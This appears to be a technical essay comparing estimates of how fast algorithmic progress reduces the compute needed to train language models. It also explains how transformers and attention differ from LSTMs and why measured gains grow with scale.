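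Some evidence suggests that the published rate is too high. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models with the same methods at different sizes, so differences between developers could not affect their results. Such experiments give a β of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. Whitfill calculates that if the experimental value is right and q does not change, the published continuous growth rate is about nine times too high. Nearly all the measured gain was in data, so the correction would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years and reduce the yearly saving from 2.7× to about 1.1×.

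Whitfill describes the calculation as a first pass, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the discrepancy and thought it came from the range of their data. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and the two scaling laws have similar slopes over much of this range.

Another possible reason is that the preferred formula sets E, the part of the loss that no model can remove, to zero. Loss that includes this part falls more slowly in percentage terms, so the fitted exponents would be smaller. Ho and colleagues gave this explanation little weight because a version that included E produced similar exponents and a halving time of 8.8 months. But that version also estimated E to be about zero, so it was a weak test. If the missing E does explain the gap, dividing by nine overcorrects.

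In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho accepted that the assumption of equal methods is clearly false and called the criticism potentially devastating. He still thinks that software progress reduces the compute needed several-fold each year, partly because different approaches have all given fast rates. The agreement between these approaches offers limited reassurance, since Whitfill's objection applies to almost any estimate based on models that developers chose to build. He suggests experiments that assign methods or compute at random, or a search for events that changed developers' compute but not their methods. A chip shortage that affected only some companies might be such an event.

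### Corrections and a wider interval

Ho and colleagues published a revised version of the paper at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, later in 2024. The halving time from their preferred formula fell from 8.4 to 6.1 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. When they pooled different versions of the formula, the median was 7.5 months, with a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. That range corresponds to a 1.5× to 64× yearly reduction in the compute needed.

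The results changed because Ho and colleagues corrected errors in the data. They also changed how they pooled the estimates so that the interval better reflected disagreement between formulas. Separately, Whitfill found a bug in their code, which Ho says made little difference to the numbers.

Ho's later summary for Epoch AI labels the range from 1.5× to 64× a 95% interval, but the published abstract gives it as a 90% interval. In an appendix to the revised paper, Ho and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.9 to 24.6 months for the halving time. A halving time of 0.9 months would reduce the compute needed by about 10,000× a year, and they say there is reason to be sceptical of the fastest values.

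The revised estimate also depends on how one counts training data. Ho and colleagues counted each text once, even if a model trained on it many times. Counting every pass reduces the median halving time to 3.0 months. When they also assumed a single pass wherever a paper did not report the number of passes, the interval was wide enough to include no progress. They preferred to count each text once because some models had trained on the same text 100 to 1,000 times, and repetition becomes less useful after the first few passes.

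The revised paper by Ho and colleagues also lowers the estimated saving from Chinchilla's split between parameters and data, from 4× to 1.6× for the largest models of the time.

The 2024 estimate is therefore most useful as a historical baseline for pre-training. Most of the models it is based on were small even by 2024 standards. They usually took no more than about 10^22 FLOP to train, a thousandth of the 10^25 FLOP that Ho and colleagues considered typical of leading models when they wrote.

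## The rate estimated from tests of capability and from prices

Since 2022, developers have put great effort into post-training, in which a model that can already predict text learns to follow instructions or solve problems step by step. Prediction loss misses much of the resulting improvement, so researchers have turned to benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Most of their estimates are higher than the 3× a year estimated from loss, and one is as high as 60×.

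Long runs of scores on the same benchmark are hard to find, because a test that every model does badly on when it is released is often too easy for the best models a year or two later.

### Separating compute from methods

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues got around this problem by putting many benchmarks on one scale. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumed that

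score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where a depends on how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both of their tests. Ho and colleagues chose the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores and set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an early test of common sense, to zero. On this scale the GPT-4 of March 2023 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

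They then related capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of a model's methods and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k from Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 model families. Models in the same family differ in size but share methods and data, so compute should explain most of the difference between them. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to capability. Using this value, they calculated b for the leading models at each date and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. Matching one year's improvement through compute alone would take about 6 times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)).

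This approach partly answers Whitfill's objection that developers with different methods also choose different amounts of compute. But it relies on only 12 models, four from each of three families. The first two families imply rates of 5× and 4× a year, while LLaMA 3.1 implies 20×, because its capability rose less with compute. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Together, the intervals for the three families run from 1× to 50×.

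Other ways of analyzing the same data give different rates. When Ho and colleagues estimated k from all models with known compute, the rate fell to 2.7×. They expected this estimate to be too low, because models with more compute also tend to use better methods. Fitting compute and release date together gave 20×. Tracking the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable ones, gave 9×. All these estimates rely on the assumption that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

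Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used similar reasoning with a different measure of capability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. This length is the model's time horizon, and between 2019 and 2025 it doubled about every seven months. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that

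growth in horizon = γ × (growth in compute + growth in efficiency)

where all three growth rates are continuous and γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when compute rises by 1%. They estimated γ at 0.454 from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

Round figures illustrate the calculation. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows at 1.19 a year, and dividing by 0.454 gives 2.62 for the growth in effective compute. If training compute quadruples each year, it accounts for 1.39 of that. The remaining 1.23 corresponds to a saving of 3.4× a year. Whitfill and colleagues got 3.5× from their actual data, with a 95% interval of 1.9× to 37×.

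The interval is wide partly because a small change in γ changes the estimate a lot. If γ were 0.40, the round figures would give 4.9×. Whitfill and colleagues also had to infer many of the horizons from benchmark scores, and they ran METR's tasks on the Llama models less carefully than METR normally does.

### Following the least compute at each level

A more direct method is to choose a level of capability and track the smallest amount of training compute that has reached it. Aaron Scher did this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, using models from 2023 to 2025. Scher measured capability with an index, published by the company Artificial Analysis, that averages ten benchmarks. For every fifth point on the index, Scher started with the first model to reach that level and added each later model that did so with less compute than any before it. The slope of a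 line through these models, plotted by date and compute, gives the yearly reduction in the compute needed.

The median across the levels was 16× a year. A weighted average of the slopes gave 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×. Scher chose the weights by judgement and gave none to the three highest levels with a measurable slope. The saving at those levels was 2×, 11× and 6× a year, though each line covered less than two months. At the other extreme, the line for a score of 45 implied a saving of 30,000× a year.

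An invented example shows how such a number can arise. Suppose these three models have the same score:

| Model | Release date | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 January | 8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| B | 1 February | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| C | 1 January, a year after A | 1 × 10^24 FLOP |

The compute required fell fourfold in the month between A and B. If that continued for a year, the saving would be 4^12, or about 17 million×. Between A and C, the saving was 8× a year, and a line fitted through all three models gives 4.6× a year. But perhaps A's developer used far more compute than necessary, and B took half a year to build. Without A, the saving is 2.1× a year. These estimates differ because they use different models, not because the methods changed.

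In a similar case, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and roughly matched its performance with about a fifth of the training compute. Ho and colleagues note that this would imply a saving of 5^12, or 244 million×, a year. Scher's line for a score of 45 begins with Grok 3, also from xAI, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less compute. Removing Grok 3 still leaves a slope of about 3,000× a year, so it isn't the only cause of the steep slope. When Scher removed both Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which critics also consider inefficient, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×.

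Ho and colleagues also tried this method and got savings of 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×. They considered it less reliable than their estimate from model families. Scher disagrees, because that estimate determines k from so few models. But Scher's lines also have little data, with only two to eight models on each. The median seems more useful than the weighted average here, because one extreme line has little effect on it.

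Scher also compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. A tenfold reduction in that time is equivalent to about 40× a year. However, the newer model was answering in its reasoning mode, which takes more compute per question.

### Distillation, preparation for tests and missing figures

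The training compute of a distilled model usually excludes the compute that its developer, or somebody else, used to train the larger model it learned from. Distillation can therefore appear to save a great deal of compute, so Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate. Scher included them because a developer trying to catch up can learn from existing models. Including them is reasonable when estimating how much compute someone needs to reproduce a capability today, but the resulting figure would be misleading for a developer with no stronger model to copy. Companies often do not disclose whether they used distillation, and including the models known to be distilled changed Ho and colleagues' estimate only from 6× to 5×.

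Developers also prepare their models for benchmarks. If a new model has trained on problems like those in the test, its score will rise more than its general ability, and the apparent saving will be too large. Test questions and answers may also leak into the training text over time. The index that Scher used gives considerable weight to tasks in which a model operates software tools. Older models score poorly on it partly because few developers trained for such tasks in 2023.

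Reasoning models are a further problem. If a small model matches a large one by using more compute for each answer, some of the compute saved in training is needed to run the model instead. Scher doesn't consider this a serious objection, since completing a task usually costs little in absolute terms. One of Scher's critics replied that the cost does matter for the most valuable current tasks.

For many important models, the compute figure is an outsider's estimate or missing. GPT-3.5 Turbo has no estimate, so GPT-4 is the first model in Scher's data to reach scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20, even though earlier models had probably passed the lower levels with less compute. Starting the lines for those four scores with such a large model makes the later savings look bigger. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 is absent for the same reason. Errors in the estimates can also distort the rate, because selecting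 for the least compute tends to favor models whose compute has been underestimated. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year, mainly because of wrong figures for a couple of models.

### Why catching up is faster

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* divides progress into parts that the other estimates combine. For 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson fitted the formula

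ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

where y is the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, after a correction for guessing. The period term is the progress that all developers shared, the developer term is each company's lasting advantage, and the remainder is specific to the model. β was 0.79, so ten times the compute added 0.79 to the left-hand side. The period term rose by 0.69 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. A developer using the old methods would therefore have needed 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5 times, as much compute.

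The midpoints of the two periods are almost 20 months apart, so the shared saving is roughly 3.5× a year. But the fit shows no further shared gain after the middle period, when the period term was already 0.70. The result also depends on which models are included. The coefficients for the ten largest developers alone imply a saving of only 2.2× over the whole time, which is not statistically distinguishable from no saving. For the larger half of those developers' models, the saving is about 51×, because extra compute seemed to add much less to their scores.

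Differences between developers were larger than the gain they shared. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft about 60 times. Even after allowing for the company and the date, a model at the 90th percentile for efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

These differences help explain why catch-up is so fast. In January 2023, Google's Flan-UL2 used the least compute of any model from a major developer that scored at least 15%. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached that score with one-fiftieth of the compute. Shared progress accounts for a factor of about 7.5, and the coefficients for Google and Nvidia account for another factor of about 10. The two factors multiply to more than 50 partly because Minitron also scored slightly higher. Including small developers raises the total reduction in compute to almost 8,000×.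 The model that uses the least compute at each date often comes from an unusually efficient company and is very successful even by that company's standards, so other developers do not necessarily improve at the same rate.

Growth in compute explained most of the gain in the highest scores. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best score on MMLU-Pro rose from 30% to 85% and training compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000. Compute alone would have raised the score by more than that. Shared progress and OpenAI's advantage over Meta added about a third as much as compute, but GPT-4.5 was relatively inefficient for an OpenAI model, which more than cancelled their contribution. The compute figures for GPT-4.5 and many other large closed models are outsiders' estimates. When Mertens and colleagues removed the models whose estimates came from one uncertain source, compute still explained most of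 the gain.

Ho and colleagues give methods a larger role. In their main estimate, better methods would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year even if compute did not grow, compared with a total rise of 0.55. One likely reason for the difference is that Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models because they had no data on the extra compute those models use to answer. After October 2024, every model that set a new record on Ho and colleagues' scale was a reasoning model.

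The faster rate still matters for some questions. *The Closing Window* examines how soon somebody could train a dangerous model on a small, unmonitored group of computers. Once a leading company has built such a model, how soon others could do so depends on the catch-up rate, including whatever distillation contributes.

### Falling prices

Prices are easier to observe than training compute, but they reflect the cost of using a model rather than training it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025 by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest market price per token. They then estimated how the cost of a given score changed over time, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

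The price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 on a mathematics competition test. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix software, the estimate is a factor of 4.7 a year, but there is so little data that the price might not have fallen at all.

Some of this decline came from competition and cheaper hardware. To reduce the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Anyone can download these models and offer them as a service, so no single company can charge much more than they cost to run. On the science questions, the price of reaching a given score with these models fell 4.6× a year. Hardware costs fell by 30% a year, which leaves 4.6 × 0.7, or 3.2×, for algorithms, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8×. The mathematics test gave 3.3×.

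These figures apply to the models that offered the best value. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given score on the science questions fell only 1.2× a year, less than cheaper hardware alone would explain. In the full set of open and closed models, the price fell about 31× a year for the highest scores on these questions and 1.7× for the lowest.

Measuring the price of a whole test is important because newer models often write much more. Scher also calculated a weighted average for the price per token, which fell 82× a year. But the smaller, newer of the two Qwen models in Scher's comparison was more expensive to use, because it cost about as much per token and needed many more tokens to answer.

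The 3× estimate for inference happens to match the one from prediction loss, but training a small model on extra text can lower the price of running a model with a given capability without lowering the cost of training. The price also depends on how efficiently the operator serves many customers at once.

### The estimates compared

The table gives the main results as yearly savings, except where it says otherwise.

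| Source | Quantity measured | Period | Method | Central value | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given capability | Models up to 2025 | Effect of compute from three model families | 6× | 1–50× across families |
| Ho and colleagues | Same | Same | Compute and date fitted together | 20× | 7–40× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Same | Same | Least compute at each level | 10× (median) | 2–400× (range) |
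| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | Training compute for a given index score | 2023–2025 | Least compute at each level | 16× (median), 57× (weighted mean) | 2–30,000× (range) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Training compute for a given time horizon | 2019–2025 | Growth in horizon minus the effect of compute | 3.5× | 1.9–37× (95%) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared saving in training compute for a given MMLU-Pro score | Late 2022 to early 2025 | Fit with separate terms for period and developer | 7.5× in total, roughly 3.5× a year | None given |
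| Gundlach and colleagues | Inference cost of a given science score, after hardware | 2024–2025 | Price trend of open-weight models | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× (90%) |

In Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed most of the training estimates. His best guess was that software progress is about 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×. This is his judgement, not a calculation from the table, and he acknowledged that his answer might change from day to day.

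He bases this partly on a comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. They took about the same compute to train, but the newer one does much better on MMLU, which suggests a compute saving of 2× to 5× a year. He also sees a reason to doubt a rate of 10× a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient, but the two designs do not look that different. He suspects that better data explains much of the gain, along with a few methods that save more compute at larger scales.

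The evidence on post-training is especially thin. Ho lists gains from individual techniques, usually 5× to 30×, and a gain of roughly 10× from early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests, but these are not yearly rates. The only yearly rate he lists is 3×, an informal figure from the AI company Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it. Scher's overall guess for catch-up, which includes post-training, is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

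Later work has mostly reused these estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, pools the inference figure from Gundlach and colleagues with three estimates for training. This gives a continuous growth rate of 0.92 a year, or about 2.5×, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the 6× estimate but uses 3× in its calculation. It multiplies this by 1.5 for better hardware and 2.5 for greater investment, and concludes that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. With 6×, the same calculation would give more than twentyfold.

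## What the transformer changed

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer architecture in 2017 for machine translation. It soon replaced the LSTM as the leading design for language models. Estimates of how much training compute it saved range from about 7× to 61×, mainly because they compare it with different older systems on different tasks.

### How an LSTM reads text

An LSTM (long short-term memory) network goes through a text from left to right and keeps a memory, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. At each token it updates the memory, and it predicts the next token from the latest version. Gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates afresh at each step, control the update:

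new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new content

Each entry in the memory has its own gates. A forget gate near 1 preserves the entry, and one near 0 erases it. The input gate sets how much of the new token's content to add. During training the network learns when to keep an entry, such as one marking a sentence's subject as plural, and when to overwrite it.

A recurrent network's memory is the same size after ten thousand tokens as after ten. This was a particular problem in translation. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) describes an early system in which one LSTM read an English sentence and passed its final state to a second LSTM, which wrote the French. That state was the second network's only information about the English sentence, however long the sentence was. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014) reports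 a BLEU score of 26.17 for a single LSTM that read the sentence forwards. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Combining five LSTMs that read the sentence backwards, so that its first words were closer to the start of the translation, raised the score to 34.81.

LSTMs also make little use of distant text when they predict the next token. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) tested this by giving trained models only the most recent tokens. Cutting the text to the last 150 tokens on Penn Treebank, or the last 250 on Wikipedia articles, raised perplexity by only about 1%.

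Training a recurrent network must follow the order of the text. The network's memory after token 500 depends on its memory after token 499, so a computer has to calculate them one after the other. It then goes back through the same steps to calculate how to adjust the parameters. It can process several texts at once, but it must store intermediate results for each, which limits how many it can handle.

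### Attention

Attention lets a model take information directly from any earlier token. Researchers had already added it to recurrent networks. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrence and used attention alone to connect the tokens.

A transformer represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers. It multiplies this vector by three sets of learned parameters to get three more vectors. The query represents the information the token needs, the key represents what the token can be matched on, and the value is the content it passes on. To compare a query with a key, the model multiplies their corresponding entries and adds up the results, which gives their dot product. Tokens whose keys have a larger dot product with the query get more weight:

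Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QK^T/√d)V

Each row of Q, K and V is one token's query, key or value, and d is the number of entries in a query or key. QK^T is a table of the dot product of each query with each key. Softmax turns each row of the table into positive weights that add to 1, by raising e to the power of each number and dividing each result by the sum of the results in that row.

This example uses the three tokens "Anna lost her" and invented numbers. Here d is 4, so √d is 2, and the query for "her" is (2, 0, 1, 0).

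| Token | Key | Dot product with query | Divided by 2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| lost | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (0, 10) |
| her | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (4, 4) |

The new vector for "her" is the weighted sum of the values:

0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.090 × (0, 10) + 0.245 × (4, 4) = (7.63, 1.88)

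Most of it comes from "Anna", so later layers of the network have information about the person that "her" refers to.

Dividing by √d keeps the dot products from growing with d, the number of entries in each vector. If the entries are independent with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the dot product has a variance of d. In the original transformer d was 64, so a typical dot product would be around 8 or −8. Without the division, softmax could put nearly all the weight on one token, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the training adjustments would then become extremely small.

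Attention on its own ignores word order, so the model adds numbers that encode each token's position. The original transformer had six layers for reading the source sentence and six for writing the translation. Each layer ran eight sets of queries, keys and values in parallel, because a single weighted average blurs together information from different tokens. With only one set, the translation score was 0.9 BLEU below the best setting. After attention, a small network processes each token separately.

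### Training on all positions at once

When a model learns to predict text, the training procedure must hide the tokens that come later. A transformer does this by setting their entries in the table of dot products to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. If the query for "lost" in the example is (1, 1, 0, 0), it has a dot product of 2 with each of the first two keys, and the full table of weights is:

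| | Anna | lost | her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| lost | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| her | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |

No row depends on the result of another, and the training text already exists, so a computer can calculate all the rows together and predict what follows "Anna", "lost" and "her" in a single pass. The layers still have to run in order, but a long text needs no more of them than a short one. This advantage disappears when the model writes new text, because each token it produces depends on the ones before it.

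Transformers also learn how distant words are related more easily than LSTMs do. In an LSTM, information from the first token of a 500-token passage must survive 499 updates to reach the last, and the error signal used in training must travel back through the same steps. In a transformer, one attention step connects the two tokens.

The drawback is that a text of n tokens has n² pairs of queries and keys to compare, so doubling its length quadruples this part of the work. Vaswani and colleagues estimate that an attention layer takes about n² × d operations and a recurrent layer about n × d², where d is now the length of a token's full vector. With their d of 512, attention takes about a tenth as many operations as recurrence for a 50-token sentence, but about ten times as many for a text of 5,000 tokens.

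These counts leave out the rest of the transformer, where computation grows only in proportion to n. Formulas in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) imply that the comparisons take n/(12d) times as much computation as everything else. For a model with a d of 1,600, they add about 5% at 1,024 tokens, but at 100,000 tokens they take about five times as much computation as the rest of the model. The rule of six operations per parameter per token leaves out the comparisons, so it works well only for fairly short texts. In some modern recurrent designs, such as the one in *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), computation grows only linearly with length.

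### The measured savings

Hernandez and Brown estimated the saving on English–French translation, and Ho and colleagues estimated it for prediction loss.

| Source | Task | Older method | Scale of training | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Translation, 34.8 BLEU | Five LSTMs combined (2014) | 4 × 10^19 FLOP for the older system | 61× |
| Hernandez and Brown | Translation, at the older system's level | Google's GNMT (2016) | 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP for the older system | 9× |
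| Ho and colleagues | Loss on WikiText and Penn Treebank | All non-transformers in their data | Calculated for 10^25 FLOP | 7.2× (95% interval 3.3–45.7×) |
| Ho and colleagues | Same | Same | Calculated for 10^22 FLOP | 6.6× (95% interval 3.2–28.2×) |

Hernandez and Brown based the 61× figure on the smaller of the two original transformers, which took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train. It matched the 2014 system about 20% of the way through training, after roughly 6.6 × 10^17 FLOP. The 2014 system used 4 × 10^19 FLOP, about 61 times as much.

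The 2014 system used so much compute partly because it needed five models to reach that score. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a survey of the compute behind well-known results, puts one of these LSTMs at about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, a fifth of the total in Hernandez and Brown's comparison. A single, better-designed LSTM might have reached the same score with less compute. GNMT, a later system that combined LSTMs with attention, is a stronger baseline, and the transformer needed only 9× less compute than it did. The 61× saving therefore includes improvements that researchers had already made to recurrent networks by 2016.

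Ho and colleagues added a term to their formula that multiplies the predicted loss of every transformer by the same constant, then fitted the formula to 103 transformers and 127 other models. They estimated that transformers had 4.6% lower loss, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 7.0%. They then calculated how much less compute a transformer would need to match the loss of a model that isn't one.

This small difference in loss corresponds to a large saving in compute because loss falls slowly in their formula, with an exponent of roughly 0.025 when a developer divides compute well between parameters and data. An older model would need about (1/0.954)^(1/0.025), or 6.6, times as much compute to make up the 4.6%. But Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.050 in their own training runs, and with that value the older model would need only 2.6 times as much. Whitfill's objection that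 the fitted exponents may be too low therefore also applies to this estimate.

Ho and colleagues compared the transformer's 7.2× gain with the 22,000× gain they estimated for all better methods over nine years. Because gains multiply, they compared logarithms, and the transformer accounted for about a fifth of the total. Its share would be 12% at the low end of the interval around the 7.2× estimate and 38% at the high end.

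The transformer's measured advantage also depends on the length of the test passages. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, in passages of 1,024 tokens, and compared models with equal numbers of parameters. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but did worse on later ones. This is consistent with LSTMs making little use of text more than a couple of hundred tokens back. The comparison doesn't show how much compute the transformer saves, because the models were matched by size. But it suggests that tests on short passages understate the transformer's advantage, and Ho and colleagues did not control for passage length.

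### Keeping the chips busy

The transformer was useful partly because it keeps GPUs busier, which a count of operations doesn't measure. GPUs are fast because they do thousands of multiplications at once, and they sit partly idle when each calculation has to wait for the previous one. Suppose an LSTM keeps a GPU busy 10% of the time and a transformer 40%. Even if both need the same number of operations, the transformer will finish in a quarter of the time and cost a quarter as much.

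Processing all the tokens of a text in parallel during training helps models that learn from long documents more than models that translate sentences. Vaswani and colleagues trained on batches of sentences with about 25,000 source tokens in total. If each sentence were 25 tokens long, an LSTM could read 1,000 of them side by side in 25 steps, but it would need 25,000 steps to read a single document of 25,000 tokens.

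According to OpenAI, the largest training runs between 2014 and 2016 used 10 to 100 GPUs, because spreading training examples over more chips brought diminishing returns. The transformer helped raise this limit, as did larger batches, specialised chips and faster connections between chips in 2016 and 2017.

The translation estimates probably include some of this benefit. Vaswani and colleagues estimated operations by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each type of GPU, and did the same for GNMT. A system that left its chips idle would appear to have used more operations than it did, so the 9× figure is closer to a saving in chip time than in operations.

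The 61× figure has a different problem, which is that it treats idle GPU time inconsistently. OpenAI's compute estimate for the 2014 LSTM allows for idle time, but the transformer figure that Hernandez and Brown used does not. OpenAI's survey gives the larger original transformer about 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP, a third of the figure from Vaswani and colleagues, which would be consistent with OpenAI's usual assumption that GPUs do useful work a third of the time. Treating both models the same way would raise the 61× to roughly 180×. Neither Hernandez and Brown nor Ho and colleagues separately measured the benefit of keeping chips busier.

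### Improving with size

The transformer also kept improving as developers enlarged it. Kaplan and colleagues found that its loss fell smoothly as parameters, data and compute grew, and some of these trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. They saw no sign of the trends levelling off at the upper end. The network's shape hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, so developers could make the model larger without redesigning it.

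The larger of the two original transformers had 213 million parameters. Four years later, Gopher had 280 billion, about 1,300 times as many. LSTMs also improve with size, but experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that they fall further behind transformers as compute increases. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may be too low because the transformer may have made it easier to use large amounts of compute effectively.

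### A single step or a faster pace

A new architecture could save compute once, or it could also speed up later improvements. These are hard to tell apart over a few years. Suppose efficiency otherwise improves 2.7× a year. If a new architecture adds a single 7.2× saving at the start, the total gain after six years is about 2,800×. Without that initial saving, a steady pace of about 3.75× a year would give the same total. After ten years, though, the faster pace would give a total almost four times as large.

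The evidence for a faster pace is weak. Ho and colleagues tested for a change of rate, and only a cut-off at the start of 2017 made a large difference. A single big step around that time could produce the same result. They also estimated the rate from non-transformers alone. The central estimate of the halving time was 8.8 months, close to the 8.4 months for all models, which would suggest that the transformer did not change the pace. But this estimate used only about half the data and was too uncertain to rule out no progress at all.

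OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs across all of AI had been growing about tenfold a year since 2012, so the transformer did not start that growth either. The transformer gave language-model developers a design that could use much more compute and keep improving. The evidence fits a single large step better than a faster rate of discovery, although the step probably became more valuable as training runs grew.

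That also makes it harder to separate the contribution of methods from that of compute. Ho and colleagues attributed 79% of the improvement from a 2016 LSTM to a 2018 transformer to the transformer's larger number of parameters. Their formula assumes that an LSTM would have gained as much from the extra compute as a transformer did. If it would have gained less, some of the 79% is due to the change of architecture.

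## Why the measured gains grow with computation

The proportion of compute that an improved method saves can vary with scale. If extra compute lowers loss faster under the new method than under the old one, the saving grows as training runs get larger. Experiments suggest that this happened when transformers replaced LSTMs, and that it may account for most of the algorithmic progress attributed to the years up to 2023. If so, developers could have achieved most of the saving only by also building larger models.

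### A formula for the gain

Suppose that the reducible loss, the part above the minimum E, falls with training compute C in this way:

old method: L − E = a × C^(−α)

new method: L − E = b × C^(−β)

Here α and β show how quickly each method improves with compute. They are not the exponents for parameters and tokens in the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. If f is the compute-equivalent gain, the new method needs only C/f to match what the old method achieves with C:

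a × C^(−α) = b × (C/f)^(−β)

Solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If α and β are equal, the exponent of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If α/β is 0.8, the gain grows as C^0.2, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. A gain of 5× at 10^16 FLOP then becomes about 79× at 10^22 FLOP, even if nobody improves either method.

The underlying difference in loss can be small. With an α of 0.08 and a β of 0.10, ten times the compute lowers the reducible loss by 17% under the old method and 21% under the new one.

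In this formula, C is the compute of the old method. Often, researchers instead know the compute of a new model and want to find how much the old method would need to match it. The exponent is then β/α − 1, or 0.25 in the example, so each tenfold rise in the new model's compute multiplies the gain by about 1.8.

At a small enough scale, the formula gives a gain below 1, meaning the new method is worse there. Ho and colleagues note that LSTMs and older image networks can be more efficient than transformers at small scales. They also expect some improvements, such as particular ways of splitting text into tokens, to fade as models grow.

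### A first test at two sizes

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, proposed dividing improvements into compute-independent advances, which help about equally at all scales, and compute-dependent ones, which help mostly at large scales and may do harm at small ones. From published results, they estimated a gain of 20–50× for the transformer, which they considered compute-dependent, and only about 1.7× for each of two compute-independent advances.

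They then trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They counted how many training steps each variant needed to reach the baseline's final loss. If a variant never reached it, they compared the variant and the baseline at the variant's best loss.

They expected three of the changes to be compute-independent. Rotary encoding marks word order by rotating the query and key vectors, and layer normalisation keeps the network's internal values within a steady range. FlashAttention does the same attention calculation but moves less data in the GPU's memory. The other two changes alter attention itself. Multi-query attention uses one set of keys and values for all the sets of queries, and sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones.

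| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| These three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Sanderson and colleagues read these results as support for their division between compute-dependent and compute-independent changes. But the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The compute-dependent changes improved but never beat the baseline, so the experiment does not show that they would help at a larger scale.

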